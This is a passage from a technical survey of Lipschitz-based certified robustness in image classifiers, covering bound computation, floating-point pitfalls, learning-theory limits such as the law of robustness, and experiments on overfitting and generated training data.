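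Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with $W^{\!\top}W$, which squares its singular values. After $n$ rounds, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then the $2^n$-th root of that. For the same matrix, the bound starts at 1.345 and falls to 1.00002 after five rounds. They calculated in exact fractions and proved the code correct with a program verifier. On three networks trained with GloRo, certified robust accuracy was at most 0.22 points lower than the original program had reported. The published figures for such networks are therefore probably close to correct, unless someone has manipulated the weights.

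A correct certifier can still fail because the network runs in rounded arithmetic. Rounding can make outputs differ by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are, so the network as executed is not a Lipschitz function. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates for normally trained networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

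Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adjacent numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the subtraction leaves large rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of images correctly, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates at the standard radius were false. In a similar CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. Murray's own certifier adds a proven bound on the rounding error and rejects these cases.

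Rounding may also affect the newest results. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit format to save time, and Brau and colleagues warn that the network's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training process.

### Attention has no global constant

The standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its central operation, attention, replaces each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements, using weights that depend on products of pairs of elements. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that attention's rate of change is unbounded in every $p$-norm.

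A sequence of three numbers, $x$, $c$ and $-c$, shows why. In the simplest form of attention, the new value of the first number is

$$\frac{x\,e^{x^2}+c\,e^{cx}-c\,e^{-cx}}{e^{x^2}+e^{cx}+e^{-cx}} .$$

Its slope at $x=0$ is $(1+2c^2)/3$, which is 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$. The slope grows without limit as $c$ increases, so no single constant works for all inputs.

Attention's slope is limited on a bounded set of inputs, so certificates are still possible in principle. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives bounds that hold near a given input. Other researchers replace the dot products with squared distances, which gives attention a global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues note, however, that this bound gets worse as the sequence grows. Some image models, including LipNeXt, use shifts instead of attention.

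Enforcing a small Lipschitz bound on a transformer can greatly reduce its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a language model with 145 million parameters that had a bound below 10 and predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, the bound had to rise to $10^{264}$, which is useless for certification. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

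## Learning theory: what a guarantee on training data implies for new inputs

Huster and colleagues hoped that a network with strong certificates on its training data would also have them on new inputs. The theorem behind a Lipschitz certificate holds at every input, so certificates are also valid on inputs the network never saw in training. But how well the network generalises determines whether the certified prediction is correct and whether the radius is large enough to be useful. In some problems, a network can certify every training example at a large radius and still do no better than guessing on new inputs under attack.

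### Stability, correctness and test scores

The certified radius at a new photograph depends only on the network's Lipschitz bound and its margin on that photograph, wherever the photograph came from. The same is true of an image of random noise, which belongs to no class.

But the margin at a new input may be much smaller than at the training examples, and the predicted class may be wrong. A network could have margins of 1 on all its training images and close to zero on new ones. Its certified radii for the new images would be valid but too small to be useful.

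Certified accuracy on a test set combines correctness and margin, but it is only an estimate, because a finite test set is a sample of the inputs that could occur. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over all of those inputs. If a network certifies 70% of 10,000 test images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10{,}000}=0.0046$, so the 95% interval is about ±0.9 percentage points. Some differences between networks on CIFAR-10 are smaller than this. Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise, because only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. If they differ on 5% of the images, the 95% interval for the difference in their scores is about ±0.4 points. Both intervals assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test images and that nobody used the test images to choose the network.

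A certificate at a training example also covers some new inputs directly. If the example has a certified radius $r$, any input at distance $s<r$ from it gets the same class, with a certified radius of at least $r-s$. With enough training data, every new input would fall within the certified radius of a training example.

CIFAR-10 is far from that point. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024), the typical distance from a test image to the nearest training image shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/28}$, where $n$ is the number of training images. Halving the distance would take about 268 million ($2^{28}$) times as many images. Prach and Lampert estimate that reducing the distance to about 1 would take at least $10^{31}$ images. This implies that the distance is roughly 9 with the present 50,000 training images. The existence proof allows a certified radius of only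 2.29 for most images.

### A generalisation bound for Lipschitz classifiers

For inputs farther from the training examples, a guarantee has to be statistical. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on the error rate for new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. It is calculated from the results on the training data and a measure of how many different labellings the family of classifiers can produce. Von Luxburg and Bousquet proved such a bound for Lipschitz classifiers in 2004. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) proves another that bounds the error rate directly.

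Suppose a classifier separates two classes by the sign of a score whose Lipschitz constant is at most $L$. If the score has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1 at all $n$ training examples, then each example has a certified radius of $1/L$.

The proof bounds the number of points that such functions can label in every possible way, with scores of at least $\gamma$ in size. Every pair of these points gets opposite labels in some labelling. Their scores then differ by at least $2\gamma$, so the points must be at least $2\gamma/L$ apart. A region of diameter $R$ has room for at most $(LR/\gamma)^k$ such points, where $k$ is the region's doubling dimension, meaning that $2^k$ balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball.

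Gottlieb and colleagues take $\gamma=1/16$, which gives at most $D=(16LR)^k$ points. A standard theorem then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on new inputs is at most

$$\frac2n\Bigl(D\,\log_2\frac{34en}{D}\,\log_2(578n)+\log_2\frac4\delta\Bigr).$$

Larger certificates on the training data improve this bound, because doubling the certified radius halves $L$ and divides $D$ by $2^k$. In this sense the theory supports the hope of 2018. But the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension. If the region is ten times as wide as the certified radius, $D$ is 160 in one dimension, 4.1 million in three and about $10^{22}$ in ten. The number of examples must be several hundred times $D$, so even in one dimension the bound falls below 100% only at about 137,000 examples.

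In the random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues, a 1-Lipschitz network certified most of its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Any bound that depends only on the training certificates, the number of examples and the family of networks must also hold for this network. However good its proof, such a bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about how the same kind of network, with the same certificates on the real labels, will perform on new images.

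*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) proves a generalisation result that does not depend on the number of layers but has the same difficulty with high dimensions.

### A problem where robustness needs far more data

These bounds show how many examples are enough, but fewer might also be enough. Prach and Lampert proved that some problems require exponentially many examples, a theorem they call "No Free Robustness".

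In their construction, each input consists of $d$ numbers. The first $d-1$ are each 1 or −1, chosen at random. A Boolean function $\phi$, which the learner does not know, turns them into a label of 1 or −1. The last number is $\delta$ times the label, where $\delta$ is tiny. For $n$ training examples, the number of dimensions is $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$. The theorem has three parts:

1. A perfectly robust classifier exists. It replaces each of the first $d-1$ numbers by its sign and applies $\phi$. No change smaller than 1 can alter its answer.
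2. Learning an accurate classifier is easy. The sign of the last number is always the correct label.
3. No learning algorithm can produce a robust classifier for most of these problems. Averaged over all functions $\phi$ and all training sets, robust accuracy is below 51%.

To prove the third part, consider an attacker who sets the last number to zero, which is a change of size $\delta$. The classifier now has to rely on the first $d-1$ numbers. These have $2^{d-1}$ possible combinations, of which the training set contains at most $n$. For any other combination, $\phi$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever the training data were, so every classifier is wrong half the time. Even if it is always right on the combinations in the training set, its average error under attack is at least

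$$\frac12\Bigl(1-\frac{n}{2^{d-1}}\Bigr)=\frac12-\frac{n}{2^d}\;\ge\;\frac12-\frac1{128}.$$

With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, 23 dimensions are enough. The first 22 numbers have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, however small $\delta$ is.

Lipschitz bounds do not cause this failure. Inputs with different labels are at least 2 apart in the Euclidean norm, so a function built from distances, like those in the existence proofs, can certify all of them at a radius of 1. Anil and colleagues proved that a large enough MaxMin network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can approximate such a function as closely as desired. The network could therefore certify all 50,000 training examples at a radius of almost 1 and still perform at chance on new inputs under attack. The learner needs more data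 or some prior knowledge of $\phi$, and a tighter bound or a richer family of networks would not help.

The result is an average over all Boolean functions, most of which are random tables with no pattern to learn. The photographs in CIFAR-10 presumably have much more structure, so the theorem doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is this hard. Prach and Lampert looked for similarly faint but informative features in CIFAR-10 and found some.

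*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves a theorem that seems to contradict theirs. For any fixed family of classifiers and any type of perturbation, requiring robustness increases the number of training examples needed by at most a constant factor. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, this is the number that guarantees a low error rate with high probability, whatever the distribution. It grows with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way.

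The two results are compatible because the easy learner and the robust learner in the construction use different families of rules. The easy learner needs only one rule, the sign of the last number. Because that rule is not robust, the robust learner needs a family that contains every possible $\phi$, which for $d=23$ has a VC dimension of about 4.2 million. In the worst case, learning from that family takes millions of examples even without an attacker.

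### Upper limits and a milder gap

Exponentially many examples are also sufficient when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose some classifier is always correct and withstands changes of up to $\delta$ in the maximum norm. Prach and Lampert show that copying the label of the nearest training example then gives an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius $\delta/2$, provided that

$$n\ge 37\,\lceil1/\delta\rceil^{d}.$$

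The proof divides the space into $\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ boxes with sides of at most $\delta$. If a test input shares a box with a training example, the two are within $\delta$ of each other, while every example of another class is at least $2\delta$ from the test input. Changing the input by less than $\delta/2$ therefore cannot make an example of the wrong class its nearest neighbor. If a box has probability $p$, the chance that the test input falls in it and no training example does is $p(1-p)^n$, which is at most $1/(en)$. Summing over all the boxes, the chance that the test input's box contains no training example is at most $1/(37e)$, or about 1%.

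For CIFAR-10 and a radius of 8/255, the formula requires about $10^{3700}$ images. The estimate of $10^{31}$ is so much lower because real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had earlier found a smaller gap in a more natural problem. The two classes are Gaussian clouds centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The entries of $\theta$ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is larger, in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. A single example $x$ with label $y$ is enough for 99% accuracy if the classifier uses $yx$ as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small amounts of signal add up over many coordinates.

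An attacker who changes every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can exploit the noise in the weights to shift the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is on the order of $\varepsilon d^{5/4}$. The score itself is only about $d$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so defending against the attack takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this number roughly doubles when $d$ quadruples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can reduce it by more than a logarithmic factor.

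Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made of 1s and −1s, where each coordinate matches the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but if each coordinate is first rounded to 1 or −1, the attack is undone and a single example is enough. They suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Rounding doesn't help in Prach and Lampert's construction, because $\phi$ is still unknown.

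On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network against simulated attacks until it fitted the training set even under attack. On test images, it was about 87% accurate without an attack and 47% with one. The gap fits their theory, but one experiment can't show that a shortage of data caused it.

Even when the data are sufficient to identify a robust classifier, finding it may be computationally infeasible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes problems in which such a classifier exists but cannot be found by any efficient statistical-query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only through estimated averages.

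### The law of robustness

Fitting noisy training data smoothly also requires a large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this for $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each and a family of functions with $p$ parameters. They make three main assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so that even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of $\sigma^2>0$.
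- The inputs come from a distribution on which Lipschitz functions rarely stray far from their average, a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a few such distributions. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions have this property.
- The parameters are not extremely large, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.

Then, with high probability, every function in the family with a training error below $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

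$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with $n$ and $d$ therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, which for CIFAR-10 is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 154 million. Fitting the labels without this requirement takes only about $n$ parameters.

The proof is easiest to see with random labels of 1 and −1. On such inputs, the values of an $L$-Lipschitz function mostly lie within about $L/\sqrt d$ of their average. To match both labels, the function has to be far from its average at many of the $n$ examples, which happens with probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit by chance only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

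About $nd$ parameters are also enough. A function can store the examples and their labels as $n(d+1)$ numbers and sum one smooth bump around each example, much like the cones in the existence proof.

Unlike the limits of layer-wise bounds, this limit applies to the true Lipschitz constant, so it holds for every activation and every method of computing a certificate. Enlarging the network can remove it. In contrast, the limit from the theorem on OR holds for networks of any size, but units that compute a maximum can remove it.

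The law describes how the required network size grows, but its proven constants are too weak to make 154 million a threshold for real networks. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants. For Gaussian inputs with CIFAR-10's dimensions and one parameter per example, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is less than 0.06, which does not rule out a 1-Lipschitz network.

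The relevant dimension may also be much smaller than the number of pixels. With Prach and Lampert's estimate of 28, $nd$ is 1.4 million, well below the parameter count of every CIFAR-10 network in the earlier benchmark table, all of which have at least 18 million. Bubeck and Sellke make a similar adjustment for MNIST, in a comparison they call highly speculative. They predict that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed, while in other researchers' experiments, robust accuracy rose steeply at about 200,000 and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion. The largest LipNeXt model has two billion, so by this rough estimate it is too small.

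The law depends on label noise, since without it a small, smooth function might fit the data perfectly. Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting as noise the few per cent of images that good models misclassify, but this is an interpretation, not part of the theorem.

### Fitting noise smoothly

The same calculation shows that, for $L$-Lipschitz functions on such inputs, the gap between training and test loss is at most about $L\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, plus terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. A 1-Lipschitz family with far fewer than $nd$ parameters therefore generalises well, but it cannot fit noisy labels. With about $nd$ parameters it may be able to fit them, but the bound no longer guarantees anything. A family too restricted to fit its training data would be expected to give similar certificates on training and test data, which is the result that encouraged Huster and colleagues in 2018.

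Bubeck and Sellke left the connection with robustness on new inputs open. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple inequality that addresses part of it. If an $L$-Lipschitz function fits the training labels exactly, its squared error under attacks of size $\rho$ is at most $L^2\rho^2$ on the training data. On new data, the error is at least the variance of the label noise, $\sigma^2$, because no function can predict noise. For labels of 1 and −1 with 5% flipped at random, $\sigma^2$ is 0.19, so with $L\rho=0.1$ the error under attack is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.19 on new data. A smaller $L$ lowers the bound on the training error, which makes the guaranteed gap larger.

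### Versions of the law with weaker assumptions

The factor of $d$ in the law comes from isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for other distributions, about $n$ parameters may be enough. Peter studies inputs for which large deviations from the average are more common than under isoperimetry. For these inputs, the original law still holds if the network is not too large compared with the number of examples. Beyond that size, Peter proves only a weaker law, in which a constant Lipschitz bound requires about $n\sqrt d$ parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. The weaker law is the best possible for some distributions and very large networks.

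The limit on parameter size is also necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks that violate the law by using enormous weights. In July 2026, Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* proved that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law whatever their weights, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. Since the slope of an $L$-Lipschitz function can change by at most $2L$ at a bend, a small Lipschitz constant limits the effect of every unit, even if the weights are huge.

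von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. This is more relevant to certificates, since no certified radius can exceed that distance, and rescaling the scores does not change it. For finite families of classifiers, where the logarithm of the number of classifiers takes the place of $p$, they found the same requirement. A classifier that fits noisy labels and keeps a large average distance to its boundary needs a family with $p$ on the order of $nd$.

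### Data from a different distribution

A Lipschitz certificate remains valid when the data source changes, but the share of predictions that are both correct and certified may differ. If the new inputs are inputs from the old distribution, each moved by at most $r$ and with its label unchanged, accuracy on them is at least the old certified accuracy at radius $r$.

The changes only need to be small on average. If inputs move by an average distance of $w$, at most a share $w/r$ of them can move more than $r$, so accuracy is at least the certified accuracy at radius $r$ minus $w/r$. For a network with 73.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, an average change of 0.01 could lower this guarantee by 7.1 points, to 66.1%. Finlay and colleagues cite earlier work that treats Lipschitz regularisation as a special case of robustness to such changes in distribution.

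Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also applies to a change in distribution, because their attacker adds the same perturbation to every input of a class without adapting it to the classifier. A learner trained on too few examples can therefore fail when the inputs of each class shift by a fixed amount.

Everyday changes in images are often larger than current certificates cover. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 exceeds the Euclidean benchmark radius.

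## Training experiments: whether the networks fail to fit or fail to generalise

A network may have weak certificates on new images because it fits its training images badly, in which case a richer family of functions or a better training method could help. It may instead fit them well but generalise badly, so more data could help. Checking the certificates on the training images shows which is the case. On MNIST, Huster and colleagues found these certificates about as weak as those on new images and concluded that the networks were underfitting. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert later trained networks with excellent certificates on the training images and much weaker ones on the test images.

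### The 2018 experiments on handwritten digits

Huster and colleagues first trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 500 units. They added a penalty to the usual training loss, equal to the layer-wise bound $\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|$ times a weight $\lambda$, and ran one series of experiments in each norm. A moderate penalty increased the certified radii. A heavier one lowered accuracy on unaltered digits and eventually stopped increasing the radii, which stayed far below what the existence proof allows. They report the same pattern on the training digits but give no figures for it.

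Adding layers helped little. In the maximum norm, the penalty made deeper networks hard to train, and in the Euclidean norm, deeper networks did only slightly better than shallow ones. Switching the penalty to the paired-layer bound improved the shallow network's certificates in the maximum norm.

A representational limit would explain these results, and ReLU networks with one hidden layer do have such a limit in both norms. But the penalty could have produced much the same pattern by itself. Write the scores as $k\,g(x)$, where $k$ is the computed bound and $g$ has a bound of 1. For an example on which $g$ has a margin of $m$ over a single rival class, the training objective is

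$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-km}\bigr)+\lambda k .$$

The bound $k$ has the same role here as the temperature in the experiments of Béthune and colleagues, where the choice of loss alone could make certificates weak. A heavy penalty keeps $k$ small, which corresponds to a low temperature, and a light penalty lets it grow. With $k=20$ and $m=0.2$, the first term is already 0.018, so a larger margin would hardly reduce the loss. Weak certificates on the training digits therefore don't prove that no permitted network had stronger ones.

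### Fitting the training images at a radius of 1

Prach and Lampert tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks have enough capacity to fit CIFAR-10. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one for 3,000 epochs (passes through the training images). Both fitted the training images robustly. The fully connected network was certifiably robust on almost all of them at a Euclidean radius of 1, about seven times the usual benchmark radius of 36/255. Both networks did much worse on test images at every radius.

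This experiment differed from their usual training in two ways, and either could make a capable network look incapable. The first was the loss. It subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy at a temperature $t$. With a single rival class and a margin of $M$, it equals

$$t\,\log\bigl(1+e^{(m-M)/t}\bigr).$$

For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of $m$ certifies a radius of $m/\sqrt2$. Prach and Lampert normally set both the offset $m$ and the temperature $t$ in the loss to 0.25, which corresponds to a radius of 0.18. To overfit, they raised the offset to $\sqrt2$, which corresponds to a radius of 1. The slope of the loss shows how strongly training pushes an image towards a larger margin. The table gives this slope as a share of its maximum, assuming a temperature of 0.25 throughout.

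| Radius already certified | Slope with offset 0.25 | Slope with offset 1.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 94% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 50% |

With the smaller offset, training almost stops widening an image's margin long before the margin is large enough to certify a radius of 1. A poor result at that radius would therefore be weak evidence about what the network can represent.

The second difference was data augmentation, which Prach and Lampert left out. Their usual training randomly crops and flips each image and blanks out a random patch. The network then rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice, so it has far more than 50,000 pictures to fit. In one experiment on a simplified version of CIFAR-10, their convolutional network certified 64% of the training images at 36/255 with augmentation and 97% without it.

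Prach and Lampert note that robust overfitting seems to need very many epochs, so a short training run can also look like a lack of capacity. Huster and colleagues report that longer training did not materially improve their training certificates, but they don't say how long they trained.

Even with augmentation and the smaller offset, the convolutional network certified 93% of the training images at 36/255 but only 62% of the test images. The gap was 31 points, whereas Huster and colleagues had seen almost none.

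The later networks had MaxMin activations, more layers and a different loss, so their success doesn't show that the 2018 networks could have fitted their data. It comes closer to confirming half of the 2018 argument, because a richer family did give strong guarantees on training data. At larger radii, however, most of the guarantees' strength did not extend to new inputs. Prach and Lampert did not train plain ReLU networks in the same way, so it is unclear how much the richer activation contributed.

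### One architecture with two losses

1-Lipschitz networks usually leave out some standard parts of image classifiers, such as batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Their absence might explain the poor generalisation. To test this, Prach and Lampert designed a single 1-Lipschitz architecture and trained it with different settings of one loss. The loss divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant $t$, subtracts 1 from the correct class's score, then applies cross-entropy.

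Suppose the correct class leads and the nine other scores are all zero. With $t=0$, a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 1 both become 3.3 after the division. The loss is the same for both, so training cannot reduce it by enlarging the margin. With $t=0.1$, the two leads become 0.10 and 2.5, so the smaller lead now gives a higher loss.

| Constant $t$ | Accuracy on test images | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
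| 0 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 76.8% | 61.7% |

The missing parts are therefore not needed for good accuracy on new images. The experiment is weaker evidence about certificates, because at $t=0$ any ordinary network can meet the Lipschitz bound by rescaling its scores. The result of 93.2% shows that the architecture can learn good decision boundaries, but not whether it could represent an equally accurate function with a wide margin. No value of $t$ that Prach and Lampert tried gave both.

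### How certified accuracy grows with the amount of data

If the networks overfit, more training images should help. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on a fixed set of images had a much smaller effect, which faded as training went on.

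The same experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest that the gain of 5 points per doubling of the data holds only in the middle of an S-shaped curve. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy hardly changed while data were very scarce. On MNIST, it levelled off as it approached 100%.

Prach and Lampert offer a tentative explanation based on distances. If a network does better on test images that have a training image nearby, its results should improve as the nearest training image gets closer. On CIFAR-10, that distance shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/28}$, so each doubling of the data reduces it by about 2.4% and could raise accuracy by a roughly constant amount. They did find that 1-Lipschitz networks do better on average on test images with a close training image, at least when closeness is measured by the angle between the two images.

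With long training, the fully connected networks performed about as well as the convolutional ones. This is unusual, since ordinary image classifiers perform much better with convolution. The result also suggests that being fully connected was not the only reason the ReLU network trained by Tobler and colleagues did poorly on CIFAR-10.

### Fine detail that ordinary networks use

In another experiment, Prach and Lampert studied what information a robust classifier has to do without. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of images varies most, then the direction at right angles to it in which the set varies most, and so on. These directions are called components, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 of them. Prach and Lampert kept only some of the components, turned the result back into images, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on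 them, both with augmentation.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

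The last 2,560 components hold only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy from them alone. The 1-Lipschitz network got almost nothing from them. When Prach and Lampert removed only components 17 to 512, ordinary accuracy was still 86%, but certified accuracy on test images fell from 62% to 35%. They see a resemblance to the construction in their "No Free Robustness" theorem. The strongest components are robust but generalise poorly, and a robust classifier cannot use the faint ones, which generalise well.

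That last conclusion may be too strong for the middle of the range. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image lies about $0.25\sqrt{3072}\approx14$ from the average image. Keeping only 2% of the variance reduces this distance to $14\sqrt{0.02}\approx2$, which puts two unrelated images about 2.8 apart. That allows a certified radius of 1.4, ten times the benchmark, although smooth images, which have little fine detail, lie closer together. Low variance alone therefore doesn't explain why the network failed even on its training images. The function it needed may have been hard to learn. The conclusion is better supported for the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance. The same calculation gives them a radius of 0.14, about equal to the benchmark, while an ordinary network still reached 39% accuracy.

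### Robust overfitting and generated images

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell in the largest LipNeXt networks, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting caused by the small number of training images. They don't report certificates on the training images, so their evidence for this explanation is what happened when they added more data.

The extra images came from a diffusion model, a program that learns to produce new pictures resembling those it was trained on.

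| LipNeXt network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters | Real | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million parameters | Real and generated | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million parameters | Real and generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

With the generated images, certified accuracy rose by 6.0 points at the smaller radius and 11.6 at the larger one. Doubling the network then helped at both radii, as one would expect if the earlier decline came from overfitting. The choice of layer mattered much less. Across seven other designs that all used generated images, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

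*On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), the final version of the earlier study of SortNet and other networks, examines when such images help. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues used 50,000 images in every epoch, 30% real and 70% generated, so generated data did not make an epoch longer. They varied the number of generated images available from 50,000 to ten million.

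The gains from generated images were largest for networks with a wide gap between training and test accuracy. SortNet is a good example because it can be trained with or without dropout, the random masking of values. With dropout, the gap on unaltered images was 4.2 points, and generated images raised certified accuracy in the maximum norm by 1.6 points, from 39.7% to 41.3%. Without dropout, the gap was 12.9 points and the gain was 4.3 points, from 37.4% to 41.7%. Dropout therefore improved certified accuracy only when SortNet was trained without generated images.

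Longer training also helped mainly when there was more training data. For the smallest LOT network, going from 200 to 600 epochs raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 63.5% to 63.8% with real images, and from 66.2% to 68.1% with generated ones. Using more than a million generated images made little further difference at any network size. Certified accuracy sometimes fell slightly as the number of generated images grew, although Brau and colleagues describe it as rising steadily. One maximum-norm distance network had a certified accuracy of 37.5% with one million generated images and 37.0% with ten million.

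With generated images, the largest LOT network classified more test images correctly, while its certified radii stayed about the same. SortNet without dropout had larger certified radii on new images but was no more accurate. Generated images made the results much worse for networks trained with interval bounds. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they warn that a different random seed can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

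### Are generated images more varied, or just easier?

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, still held that Lipschitz networks underfit. They argued that such a network uses much of its capacity to memorise hard images, including outliers and those close to the decision boundary, and that generated images, which are easier on average, leave more capacity to learn a robust boundary. As evidence, they report that training accuracy rises faster on generated images. They also varied the mixture of real and generated images for a single network.

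| Real to generated images | CIFAR-10, certified at 36/255 | CIFAR-100, certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Both explanations fit this table. Generated images were easier, but there were also far more of them, so the network trained on each one less often.

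The experiments of Altstidl and colleagues better separate the effect of easier images from that of reduced overfitting. They always trained on a mixture of 70% generated images, so the average difficulty of an epoch stayed the same whether those images came from a stock of 50,000 or a million. Results improved until the stock reached about a million, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed, which easier images alone would not explain. This points to overfitting as the main problem on CIFAR-10, although easier images may also help.

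Capacity may matter more once data are plentiful. Hu and colleagues added eight wide fully connected layers to a network already trained with generated images, and certified accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.4%, or to 73.7% with sixteen layers. Better ways of constraining these layers raised it to 75.6%, and a better generator and mixture raised it to 78.1%. The complete network reached 69.2% when trained on real images alone, less than the 70.0% the smaller network reached with generated images. Prach and Lampert also found that adding generated images without enlarging the network brought smaller and smaller gains.

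### What the generator can contribute

The diffusion models in these CIFAR-10 experiments were trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifiers, so their output can't contain facts about cats or trucks that were absent from those images. A generator does add its own way of generalising from them, which comes from its design and training.

On CIFAR-10, a generator trained on the original photographs helps considerably, so those photographs must contain information about robust classification that ordinary training of 1-Lipschitz networks fails to extract. This is a different kind of data shortage from the one in the problem behind the "No Free Robustness" theorem, where a generator trained on the same examples would be useless because the labels of unseen combinations are random.

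Some outside information did enter through a filter. Hu and colleagues discarded the 20% of generated images whose intended label was scored as least likely by a classifier pretrained on 940 million other photographs. LipNeXt also used the remaining images. But with equal numbers of real and generated images, the filter added only 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 to 1.2 on CIFAR-100. Altstidl and colleagues used no such filter, and the largest LOT network still improved from 64.4% to 69.1%.

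Generated images probably help much less than the same number of new photographs would. At 5 points per doubling of the training set, LipNeXt's gain of 6.0 points corresponds to 1.2 doublings, or a training set of about 115,000 real images. This comparison is rough because the rule comes from smaller networks and gains shrink at high accuracy.

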